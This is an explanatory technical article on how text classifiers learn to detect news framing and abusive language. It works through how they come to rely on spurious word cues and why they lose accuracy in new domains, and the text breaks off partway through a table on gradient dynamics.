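# Why text classifiers for framing and other subtle concepts rely on word cues and fail in new domains

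## How text classifiers learn to detect framing

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which people label thousands of examples by hand and an algorithm adjusts the program until its output matches their labels. Spam filters work this way, and since the 2010s researchers have tried the same method on subtler properties of text, such as how a news article frames an issue, whether a sentence makes an argument, or whether a report is slanted. Classifiers for these concepts often score well on new text from the same source as their training examples, but lose much of that accuracy on text about another issue or from another newspaper or country. The usual explanation is that the classifier has learned to rely on words that happen to accompany each label in its training data, and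 that these words accompany other labels elsewhere.

### What a frame is

Most researchers cite the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman defines framing as selecting certain aspects of "a perceived reality" and making them "more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a certain definition of a problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which singled out civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in an article include none of them.

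A classifier's only input is the words on the page, but Entman points out that what a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He also notes that salience depends on the reader, so a single mention in an obscure corner of an article can stand out to someone whose beliefs it fits.

Researchers also use "framing" in a narrower sense, equivalence framing, which means putting the same facts in different words. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, 72 percent of subjects chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the identical programme when told that 400 would die. Emphasis framing changes which considerations come up. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of warning smokers about their own health or about their family's.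 Work on automatic detection has mostly dealt with emphasis framing, and it typically tries to identify the one dominant frame of a text, according to *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023).

Texts about the same issue, or policy subject, can frame it differently. *Issue Framing in Online Discussion Fora* (Hartmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two statements about immigration: "Illegal workers depress wages" and "This country is abusing and terrorizing undocumented immigrant workers". The first is about economic consequences, while the second evokes morality. The same frame can also appear across issues, so a forum post about same-sex marriage saving money counts as economic too. The two immigration statements also use different terms for the workers, but swapping "illegal" and "undocumented" does not change either frame, because "Undocumented workers depress wages" is still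 about wages. This is obvious to a human reader, but a program may fail to learn it from labelled examples.

Several other labels resemble framing. Stance is a position for or against something, and it can stay the same while the frame changes. In *Testing and Comparing Computational Approaches for Identifying the Language of Framing*, Baumer, Elovic and colleagues (2015) note that some people argued for military action in Syria on humanitarian grounds and others on grounds of regional security. According to *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023), political bias in the news is typically deliberate, whereas framing may be an accident of limited space. Argument detection asks whether a passage gives a reason for a claim, and implicit abuse demeans someone without using a slur. All of these labels depend on how words combine, on context and on the reader's judgement. When Baumer and colleagues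 asked students to highlight the framing language in an article on health care, they found that a student might mark only "but", a word few people would put on a list of framing words, because it signalled a turn in the argument.

### The codebook and the corpus

Researchers have to define a set of frames before they can train a classifier to detect them. Many used a separate list for each issue, which made comparison across issues impossible. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) proposed a general list, the Policy Frames Codebook, with fourteen categories and an "Other". Frames specific to one issue fall within these general categories. For example, the "innocence" frame in the death penalty debate belongs to fairness and equality.

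| Category | What the text brings up |
|---|---|
| Economic | Costs, benefits and other financial effects |
| Capacity and resources | Whether there are enough people, money, space or working systems |
| Morality | Religious or ethical duty |
| Fairness and equality | How evenly rights, punishments and resources fall on different groups |
| Legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence | Rights, freedoms and legal authority |
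| Policy prescription and evaluation | Particular policies and whether they work |
| Crime and punishment | Lawbreaking, enforcement and sentences |
| Security and defense | Threats to a person, group or nation |
| Health and safety | Illness, health care, sanitation, public safety |
| Quality of life | Effects on happiness, wealth and daily routine |
| Cultural identity | Customs and values of a social group |
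| Public opinion | Polls and general attitudes |
| Political | Parties, elections, lobbying, manoeuvring |
| External regulation and reputation | Relations with other countries and standing abroad |
| Other | Any frame outside the rest |

In *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) used these categories to label thousands of articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The articles came from keyword searches of thirteen US newspapers, mostly for the years 1990 to 2012. Card and colleagues cut each article to about 225 words and removed its source, author and date. Nineteen undergraduates worked as annotators over the life of the project. For each article, an annotator marked every category present and highlighted the spans of text that cued it, which could be any length and could overlap.

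The annotator also chose the article's primary, or dominant, frame, and most later classifiers are trained to predict this label. In an example from Boydstun and colleagues, a story about the economic impact of immigration that also discusses immigrants' quality of life and cultural assimilation gets three codes, with Economic as the primary one. Annotators often disagreed. Two of them marked the same passages of a *Denver Post* editorial as economic, but one labeled its opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion.

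The project later added gun control, the death penalty and climate change. The mix of frames varies widely by issue. In the samples that Boydstun and colleagues set aside for testing, annotators found the health and safety frame in about 38 percent of the smoking articles, 9 percent of the immigration articles and under 5 percent of those on same-sex marriage.

### Four ways from a text to a label

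Take "Illegal workers depress wages" as a very short article, and suppose that the correct label is Economic.

The oldest method is a word list. A researcher lists terms for each frame, and the program counts matches without any training. If "wages" and "taxes" are on the Economic list and "illegal" and "court" are on the Legality list, a sentence with one word from each list scores one match for each frame, and the program needs a rule for ties. The program misses an article about falling "pay" until someone adds that word to the Economic list.

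A linear classifier replaces the list with weights that an algorithm estimates from labelled articles. Boydstun and colleagues trained a separate one, a logistic regression, for every category on every issue. The input is a long row of ones and zeros: x_i is 1 if word i of the vocabulary occurs in the article and 0 if it does not. (Other versions use counts.) For immigration the vocabulary had 10,594 words and the training set 2,466 articles. The classifier computes a score and turns it into a probability that the frame is present:

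s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training finds weights w that make the annotators' labels probable, while a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes many of them to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Economic classifier has b = −1 and weights of 1.8 for "wages", 0.6 for "workers", −0.4 for "illegal" and 0 for "depress". Then s = 1.0 and p is about 0.73. A Legality classifier with b = −1 and a weight of 0.9 for "illegal" alone would give about 0.48, so the predicted frame is Economic.

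Boydstun and colleagues ranked the words in their classifiers by impact, which is a word's weight multiplied by how often it occurs in the test articles. "Illegal" was among the top twenty words for each of the three most common immigration frames, and "monday" was in the top twenty for constitutionality. Word order has no effect, so "Wages depress illegal workers" would get the same score as the original.

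A fine-tuned encoder can take order into account. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks that their developers first train on large amounts of unlabelled text. The encoder splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer the vectors of the surrounding tokens alter every token's own vector. "Depress" therefore ends up with one vector beside "wages" and a different one beside "patients". A final layer converts the result into a score z_k for each frame k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

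p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_15))

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on labelled articles to reduce −log p for the correct frame. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, this way. They used up to 512 tokens per article and at most ten passes through the data, stopping early if the loss on a separate validation set failed to improve for three passes. For the example sentence, such a model might output 0.8 for Economic and 0.1 for Legality, but these probabilities don't show whether it relied on the combination of "depress" and "wages" or on "wages" alone.

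A prompted model needs no training on labelled articles. Daffara and colleagues use a prompt template that contains the article, the annotation guidelines and an instruction to pick exactly one of fifteen numbered categories, and the model generates a number. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) had the small open model Llama3-8B write out intermediate steps before giving the final label. It was told to summarise the text, name at least two possible frames and compare them using the definitions. For an article about a GPS device to help migrants cross the US border, the model compared Legality with Security and chose Legality.

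"Illegal workers depress wages" would presumably fit either Economic or Legality, but the guidelines of Daffara and colleagues use a very similar headline, "Immigration debate: Illegals take jobs from Americans", to illustrate Capacity and Resources. A model that followed this example would choose Capacity and Resources, and it would be hard to call that a misreading, because the boundaries between categories are partly a convention of the codebook.

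### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of articles for which the classifier's label matches the annotators'. Because accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, researchers compare it with a majority-class baseline, which gives every article the most common label. Daffara and colleagues report that this baseline reaches 0.21 on the Media Frames Corpus. Their fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.67, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model that they prompted without labelled examples, reached 0.46.

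A classifier can have high accuracy if it does well on common frames and ignores rare ones. Macro F1 penalizes this by averaging the F1 scores of all the frames, so that each counts equally. For a given frame, precision is the share of articles labeled with the frame that have it, and recall is the share of articles with the frame that are labeled with it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The dummy classifier above has a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 1 on the most common frame, for an F1 of about 0.35, and scores zero on the other fourteen, so its macro F1 is about 0.02.

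The gap between the two measures can be large. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues drew two samples of 700 immigration articles, one with the natural mix of frames and one with 50 articles for each of fourteen frames. When they prompted Llama3-8B for a label without the intermediate steps, it agreed with the annotators on 40 percent of the natural sample and 28 percent of the balanced one. Macro F1 was nearly the same for both, at 0.20 and 0.19. They attribute the higher agreement on the natural sample largely to the dominance of frequent frames.

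Kunjar and colleagues trained Naive Bayes, another method that ignores word order, to mark seven frames as present or absent in news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. It agreed with the human coder 83 percent of the time, but the frames were present in only 20 percent of cases on average, so a program that always answered "absent" would have agreed 80 percent of the time. The F1 score of 0.43 is a better measure of how well the classifier detected the frames.

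These scores are meaningful only for articles that the classifier didn't train on, because it could have memorised the others. Researchers therefore divide their data. Daffara and colleagues used 21,751 examples from the corpus for training, 3,107 for validation and 6,214 for the final test. In *Framing Unpacked*, Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues (2021) divided 5,933 immigration articles into ten parts with the same mix of frames.

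Randomly splitting articles into training and test sets guards against memorisation but little else, because both sets contain the same newspapers, issues, years and annotators. If "illegal" accompanies Legality in the training articles, it does so about as often in the test articles, and a classifier that relies on the word is not penalised. The test score therefore estimates in-domain accuracy, or performance on more text from the same pool. Measuring out-of-domain accuracy requires text from an issue, newspaper, country or period that the training data lacks, or from another medium, such as the online forum posts on which Hartmann and colleagues tested classifiers trained on news. For a classifier trained on smoking and tested on same-sex marriage, the share of articles using the health and safety frame would fall from nearly two in five to fewer than one in twenty.

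## When a word cue is spurious and when it is evidence

A classifier that relies on "illegal" to detect the Legality frame may be using legitimate evidence, since articles about the law use the word more than others and a human coder would notice it too. Researchers call a cue "spurious" if a classifier should not trust it. In the broadest sense, that covers any cue that predicts a label in the training data without determining it, but researchers disagree about what more the term should mean. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three senses in work on language processing: a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, a correlation that fails in new contexts, and any correlation between a single word and a label. Most frame words are acceptable cues under the first sense, but none are under the third.

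### Treating every informative word as spurious

The strictest sense comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent speaker knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would read the rest of the review before judging. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. Write x_i = 1 if word i is present and y = 1 for a positive label. With two labels, the condition is

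p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every word i

They argue that all complex language understanding tasks are of this kind, so any departure from 0.5 is spurious. Frames are not equally common, so 0.5 (or 1/15 for fifteen frames) is the wrong benchmark. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the argument works just as well if the condition is independence, meaning each label is as common among texts with the word as it is overall.

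Gardner and colleagues imagine a biased collector of texts to show how a departure arises. A fraction f of all texts contain the word, and half of those have label 1. The collector draws a text at random. If the text contains the word and has label 0, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. The collector keeps all other texts.

There are two ways to end up with a text that has both the word and label 1. The first draw may be such a text, which has probability f/2. Or the collector may discard the first draw, which has probability fr/2, and get such a text later. Therefore

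P(word and label 1) = f/2 + (fr/2) × P(word and label 1) = f / (2 − fr)

The same reasoning gives the probability of ending up with a text that has the word and either label:

P(word) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) × P(word) = (2f − fr) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first result by the second gives

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out, so the distortion is the same for rare and common words. The probability of label 1 given the word is 0.5 if r = 0 and 1 if r = 1. If a collector discards half of the unwanted texts, r = 0.5 and 50 texts with the word and label 0 remain for every 100 with the word and label 1, so the probability is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

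Gardner and colleagues use the collector to represent anything that makes some combinations of word and label scarcer than they could be, not to describe how people think. Nobody assembles a news corpus this way, but a newspaper that seldom runs stories about the daily lives of badly paid workers would have the same effect, because its articles would rarely combine "wages" with the Quality of life frame.

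Whether anyone can detect the bias depends on n, the number of texts with the word. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test that compares p̂, the observed share with label 1, with 0.5:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Suppose that p̂ is 0.67. With 25 occurrences, z is about 1.7, which an unbiased word would reach by chance about one time in twenty. With 100 occurrences, z is about 3.3, which would happen by chance less than once in two thousand times. A vocabulary contains thousands of words, so a few will reach even 3.3 by chance, and Gardner and colleagues raise the threshold to allow for this. For the 10,594-word immigration vocabulary of the previous section, their correction would require a z of about 4.8, which a word with this p̂ would reach at just over 200 occurrences.

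Collecting more text in the same way doesn't remove the bias. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which falls from about 0.09 at 25 occurrences to 0.05 at 100, but p̂ settles around 0.67, not 0.5. (The published variance formula squares one term too many, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) A larger corpus therefore has more words with a detectable bias. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of such words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "Nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction, as one might expect, but the words with the strongest statistical link to the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

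This definition is useful for building a test of language understanding, which is the main goal of Gardner and colleagues. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately. A political scientist who wants to count frames in a million articles also needs accurate classification, but the classifier must keep working on the next issue. The definition gives little guidance there because it treats all informative words alike. By this standard, "Monday", which the immigration classifier of Boydstun and colleagues used, is as spurious as "court", although only "court" is related to the law.

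It is also unclear why the rule should cover only single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. A model can still memorise the word pairs and classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

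### Asking what would happen if the word changed

Eisenstein separates words like "monday" from words like "court" by asking whether the label would change if someone edited the word. The argument uses a miniature grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Every review names a food, follows it with a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with a description such as "delicious". The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

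| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much the reviewers prefer pizza. If α = 0.5, three-quarters of the pizza reviews are positive, and a classifier that uses only the food word will be right 75 percent of the time. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the label, even though replacing it doesn't change the label: "the pizza was greasy" and "the sushi was greasy" are both negative. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α might be −0.5, and the same classifier would be right only 25 percent of the time.

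A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. In the second part of the grammar, a positive review says that the food either "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative review says that it either "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of positive reviews and 80 percent of negative ones contain no negation. If the two kinds of review are equally common, a review containing "delicious" is positive about 82 percent of the time, and one containing "wasn't" is negative about 67 percent of the time. If instead exactly half of each kind contain a negation, "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews and doesn't help predict the label by itself, although replacing it with "disappointing" would still flip the label of every review that contains it.

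A word can predict a label that doesn't depend on it. The reverse, where a label depends on a word that doesn't predict it, requires an exact balance that real text almost never has. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be informative in practice, so knowing that a word is informative does little to show whether it is a threat.

Whether a word cue is spurious depends on why it is informative, which word counts can't show. In the first version of the grammar, "pizza" and "delicious" both accompany positive reviews. A person has to understand what the words mean and what the label is for to know that the verdict depends on "delicious" and not on "pizza". Eisenstein considers this domain knowledge indispensable. It also gives a reason to expect "pizza" to be the less reliable cue with new reviewers, since tastes vary between groups while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable.

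Any English speaker can tell whether an edit turns a good review into a bad one, but deciding whether an edit changes a sentence's frame from Economic to Capacity and resources requires familiarity with the codebook, and trained coders sometimes disagree.

Eisenstein's test also has a limitation. It puts "wasn't" and "delicious" in the same class because editing either word changes the sentiment, even though "wasn't" expresses no sentiment on its own.

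### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, address when a word cue is spurious and when it is evidence using two probabilities from the theory of causation, defined for a word w and a label y.

The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain w and have label y. It is the probability that the label would stop being y if a different word stood in w's place:

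PN = P(label without w ≠ y | text contains w, label = y)

The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that lack w and have some other label. It is the probability that putting w in would make the label y:

PS = P(label with w = y | text lacks w, label ≠ y)

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over the contexts in which they apply. They define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. Strictly, a word would have to produce the label in every context to be non-spurious, and they acknowledge that perhaps no word does. In practice, they count a word as non-spurious if its PS is high.

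Their two main examples, a director's name and the word "not", both have a low PS. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film, and adding "Spielberg" to a bad review does not make it positive, so the name's PN is also low and the name is irrelevant. In the sentence pair "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and "The differential will not grow", the second sentence contradicts the first, and nobody could tell without seeing the "not". The word therefore has a high PN, and even a perfect reader has to use it. Its PS is low because adding "not" to an arbitrary pair of sentences often does not produce a contradiction.

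Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by masking a feature, having a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelling the results themselves. On a random sample of 20 examples, their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is too small to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7, but large enough to show that punctuation differs from the other two. The method is labour-intensive because a person has to read every altered text.

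Whether a word cue is spurious can also depend on the sentence. Joshi and colleagues point out that a film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in a review that calls a film as good as *Titanic*.

### Three frame cues

None of these three papers tests frame words, but one can roughly infer from the coding rules what each definition implies for them. *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) expanded the short definitions of 2014 into a 44-page guide with examples and default rules. The entries in this table are judgements based on those rules and on trial substitutions, and nobody has measured them. "Monday" is included for comparison.

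| Cue and frame | Does it predict the frame? | Would replacing it change the frame? | Would adding it produce the frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wages", Economic | Yes | Often in a sentence, rarely in a long article | Rarely |
| "Second Amendment", Legality | Yes | Often, unless the replacement is also legal | Rarely |
| "Clinton", Political | Yes | Not if the replacement is another politician | Usually for a passage, rarely for a whole article |
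| "Monday", Legality | Yes, in immigration news | No | No |

All four are spurious according to Gardner and colleagues, since all four are informative. The other two definitions give more varied results.

The sentence "Illegal workers depress wages" stays Economic if "prices" replaces "wages", but not if "morale" does. The word "wages" therefore has a fairly high probability of necessity (PN) in this sentence, and it passes Eisenstein's test because changing it can change the label. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low because the word also appears in text with other labels. Boydstun and colleagues list effects on wages under Economic, but they put "terrible wages" under Quality of life when the subject is the hard lives of immigrant workers.

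Two passages in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (Roy and Goldwasser, 2020) show how hard it can be to tell a spurious word cue from evidence. One, adapted from the left-leaning site Alternet, describes undocumented employees who work seven days a week for less than the minimum wage. The other, adapted from the right-leaning Breitbart, blames mass immigration for "stagnant wages" among Americans. Roy and Goldwasser treat both as Economic, with "wage" as the common indicator. Under the codebook's rule on harsh working conditions, the Alternet passage would fit Quality of life at least as well.

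A word can be good evidence for one label and poor evidence for another. "Wage" suggests an Economic frame, but not which side the writer is on. Roy and Goldwasser ranked the single-word indicators of each frame by their prominence in left-leaning and in right-leaning articles. On average, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the issue, compared with only 0.25 to 0.40 for phrases of two or three words, such as "minimum wage". Single words still helped distinguish left from right. A simple classifier using only these words reached F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.82, but the phrases did better on all three issues.

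**"Second Amendment".** Hartmann and colleagues include a forum post whose writer does not see handgun restrictions in Washington as "a clear violation of the Second Amendment". The correct label is Legality. If the post said "a clear violation of common decency", it would be about morality, so the phrase has a high PN here. Replacing it with "the Constitution" would leave the label unchanged, so the estimate of PN depends on the replacement chosen. Adding the phrase to a report on a poll would not make it a Legality story, because Boydstun and colleagues assign stories about polls on Second Amendment issues to public opinion, which lowers the phrase's PS.

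The mention of the Second Amendment is a very strong cue to the frame, but all three neural networks that Hartmann and colleagues tested missed it. They predicted Policy prescription, perhaps because of the words "restrictions on handguns". The main training data were news articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, where the Second Amendment presumably seldom comes up. A classifier can fail because it hasn't learned a useful cue, not only because it relies on a spurious one.

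**A politician's name**, unlike Spielberg's, is usually evidence for the label. Boydstun and colleagues instruct coders to mark mentions of political figures and parties as Political, and their examples include Clinton, Bush and Gore. Adding such a name to a passage is therefore usually enough to make the label Political, so PS is high and the name is hardly spurious by the definition of Joshi and colleagues. The name does fail Eisenstein's test if the edit replaces one politician with another: "Clinton courts Iowa voters" and "Bush courts Iowa voters" have the same frame.

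The two tests disagree because they treat different things as the cue. The frame depends on whether the passage mentions a politician, not which one. A classifier will still work when there is a new president if it has learned the general category, but not if it has learned a list of names. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020), which covers the years 2000 to 2017, lists "obama", "bush" and "clinton" among the twenty words most typical of the Political frame. These names are accurate cues for that period but will become steadily less accurate for later articles.

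The rule about names also has exceptions. A story about Barack Obama's relationship with African American voters belongs to Cultural identity, as does one in which a group invokes Reagan or Lincoln as a symbol. A name is also weak evidence for the primary frame of a whole article. If a senator spends most of a story explaining a bill, the senator's name still counts as Political, but the story is about policy.

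### Whether frame words are irrelevant or merely insufficient

A classifier would do better to ignore frame cues if most of them resemble "monday", but it would lose evidence by ignoring them if most resemble "not". The strongest cues seem to be mainly like "not", although this conclusion rests partly on analysis and partly on indirect measurement.

*A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* lists the top twenty words for each frame. Of the sixty words listed for the Economic, Legality and Political frames, fifty-five have a clear connection to the frame, such as "investors", "plaintiffs" and "voters". The exceptions are three politicians' names, "mr" in the Political list and "its" in the Economic one. However, a classifier also uses thousands of weaker cues, and words like "monday" are probably more common among them. Economics, law and politics also have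 unusually distinctive vocabularies, so other frames may have fewer clearly connected words.

*Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger and colleagues, 2018) gives a better measure of how well words alone can identify frames. For each frame, Field and colleagues took the 250 words whose frequency rose most, relative to the whole corpus, in passages that annotators had marked with that frame. They then added words with similar meanings. Their program ignores context and labels a frame as present if an article contains at least three words from its list. On immigration articles from the Media Frames Corpus, it reached an F1 score of 0.80 for both Legality and Political, 0.69 for Economic and 0.31 for Morality. Morality was rare in those articles. On articles about same-sex marriage, where Morality was common, its score was 0.65.

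The words are informative, but counting them often picks the wrong primary frame. Field and colleagues chose the frame whose word list had the most matches in an article, and they were right 57.3 percent of the time. One reason is that most articles use several frames. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), the language model GPT-5-mini found an average of 3.72 of the codebook's frames per article across 1,000 articles, counting even faint ones. "Wages" in such an article might belong to the main frame or to one of two or three minor ones.

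These results bear on sufficiency. Necessity is harder to establish for a single word, because a writer can always express the same frame in other words. An article about pay will also mention jobs, employers and costs, so deleting "wages" would leave its frame intact. Measured alone, "wages" would have a PN near zero and look as irrelevant as "Spielberg", but only because other words carry the same information. If someone removed every reference to pay, prices, costs and jobs, few articles could still be Economic. Joshi and colleagues allow a feature to be more complex than a single word. For whole articles, the sensible feature is the group of words that express the same idea, which is necessary in most cases even though each member is dispensable. By contrast, removing "Monday" and every other day of the week would change no frame.

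The codebook also makes it harder to separate cues that are evidence from cues that are accidental, because many of its rules assign a frame by default. Boydstun and colleagues tell coders to treat mentions of refugees as Health and safety, the National Rifle Association as public opinion unless it is lobbying, and climate change with no other cue as Capacity and resources. An outsider who found a classifier linking "refugee" to Health and safety might well call the link spurious, but the coders were following an instruction. Boydstun and colleagues also tell coders that context should always take precedence over these defaults. In death penalty stories, for example, the name of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, signals Security and defense by default, but the headline "McVeigh's family expected the worst" is coded as Quality of life.

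Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this kind of default in general. In 2022, the expected answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden, but in a conversation about 2019 the right answer would be Donald Trump. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so readers need a most likely interpretation to fall back on. By this reasoning, a classifier should learn that "wages" usually means an Economic frame, but it makes a mistake if it keeps that interpretation when the rest of the article indicates a different frame.

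This fault is harder to correct than reliance on "monday". A classifier's output should stay the same whichever day of the week an article mentions, so a developer can aim for that. The output should sometimes change when an article mentions "wages" and sometimes not, so there is no such simple target. Deleting the cue is a poor solution. When Joshi and colleagues erased a necessary feature from a model's internal representation, its accuracy fell sharply, whereas erasing an irrelevant one made little difference.

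## Why training favours word cues

Training adjusts a classifier until it makes fewer errors on the labelled articles. Any word that predicts the label helps reduce those errors, whether or not the label depends on it, so a classifier can learn to use a word like "monday". Classifiers often rely on word cues even when they could learn a better rule from the same articles, partly because of how researchers collect their data and partly because of the order in which gradient descent, the standard training method, picks up patterns.

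### Two senses of overfitting

Overfitting usually means fitting coincidences in the training sample. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that a word unrelated to either appears in five training articles. The chance that all five have the same label is one in sixteen, so about sixty of a thousand such words would look like perfect cues. A held-out test can detect a classifier's reliance on these words because the coincidences don't recur in new articles and its accuracy drops. More training data reduces the problem.

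A classifier can also overfit to real patterns in a dataset that hold only for text collected the same way. A random split leaves these patterns in the test set too. More articles from the same source don't help, because the bias that Gardner and colleagues derived doesn't depend on sample size. Early stopping doesn't help much either if the validation articles come from that source, because a cue that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss.

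In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. In ten-fold cross-validation, where every test tweet is new to the classifier, it reached a macro F1 of 0.80. But on five other collections of abusive language, it scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

### How cues enter the data

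Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1 to 3 percent of tweets are abusive, so annotators who read a random sample would label thousands of harmless tweets to find a few dozen abusive ones. Researchers therefore collect tweets where they expect to find abuse. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for particular query words, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should be football commentators. The four words most strongly associated with abuse in their data are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset that is close to a random sample, the top ten words are all insults, slurs or swear words.

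Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70 percent of them abusive, although at most 5 percent were. When they removed 25 topic words that they judged irrelevant to abuse and retrained the classifier, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 query words instead lowered it to 0.76. These are large effects for about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, and they understate the problem because other biased words remained. A classifier could also do well by recognising particular authors' favourite topics and turns of phrase, because one account had written 99 percent of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70 percent of the sexist ones.

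Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. The last column here averages their scores for a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on each of the other five.

| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1, same dataset | Average F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Near random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Near random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi | Near random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
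| Warner | By topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem | By topic | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Kumar | By topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Scores should be lower on datasets where abuse is less explicit. The Waseem data break that pattern only when the classifier is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, and its score drops the most when it is tested on others. But the size of the drop doesn't reflect sampling bias alone, since the Kumar data were also sampled by topic and show the smallest drop. The datasets also come from different platforms and their creators defined abuse differently, which would lower scores across datasets even if no classifier relied on spurious cues.

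Word cues arise less directly in framing corpora, where the keywords that Card and colleagues used to find articles on an issue become cues for a frame only because frames are concentrated in certain issues. The health and safety frame, for example, is far more common in articles on smoking than in those on immigration or same-sex marriage. At the rates Boydstun and colleagues reported, if a training set had equal numbers of articles on these three issues, roughly three-quarters of its health and safety articles would be about smoking. The word "cigarette" would then raise the probability of the frame from about 17 percent to 38 percent, although it does not indicate whether a particular smoking article concerns health, taxes or lawsuits.

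A classifier trained on only three issues has few examples that separate an issue's vocabulary from a frame's. A corpus of thirty issues would weaken the link between the word "cigarette" and the health frame, but annotation is expensive and most corpora cover only a handful of issues. In a small corpus, some words also correlate with a frame by chance, and there are few examples of any given exception to these patterns.

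### A cue that is right 900 times in 1,000

Exceptions to a word cue matter because they are the only training examples on which the cue and a better rule disagree. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 articles, half are labelled Economic, and the word "wages" appears in 450 of those and in 50 of the others. The presence or absence of the word matches the label in 900 articles. A feature that is harder to learn, whether the article as a whole treats the issue as a matter of money, matches the label in all 1,000.

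Write y = 1 for Economic and −1 for the rest. Let c be 1 if "wages" is present and −1 if it is absent, and let h be the harder feature, coded the same way. The classifier's score is

s = w × c + v × 0.1h

The factor of 0.1 represents how much weaker the harder feature is in the classifier's input than a single word. Training starts with both weights, w and v, at zero. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ys)), and the loss for each article is −ln p. Under gradient descent, each article's contribution to a weight's update is proportional to 1 − p, the probability given to the wrong label, multiplied by the value of the feature.

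At the start, p is 0.5 for every article. The 900 articles that fit the cue push its weight up by 0.5 each and the 100 exceptions push it down by 0.5 each, for a net push of 400. All 1,000 push the harder feature's weight up, but only by 0.05 each, for a total of 50. The cue's weight therefore grows eight times as fast as the harder feature's.

If the cue were the only feature, its weight would settle at ln 9, or about 2.2. The classifier would then give the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the 900 articles and 0.1 in the exceptions. Its accuracy would be 90 percent, both on these articles and on held-out ones from the same source. The pushes at that point are very different:

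| | At the start | Once the cue is fitted |
|---|---|---|
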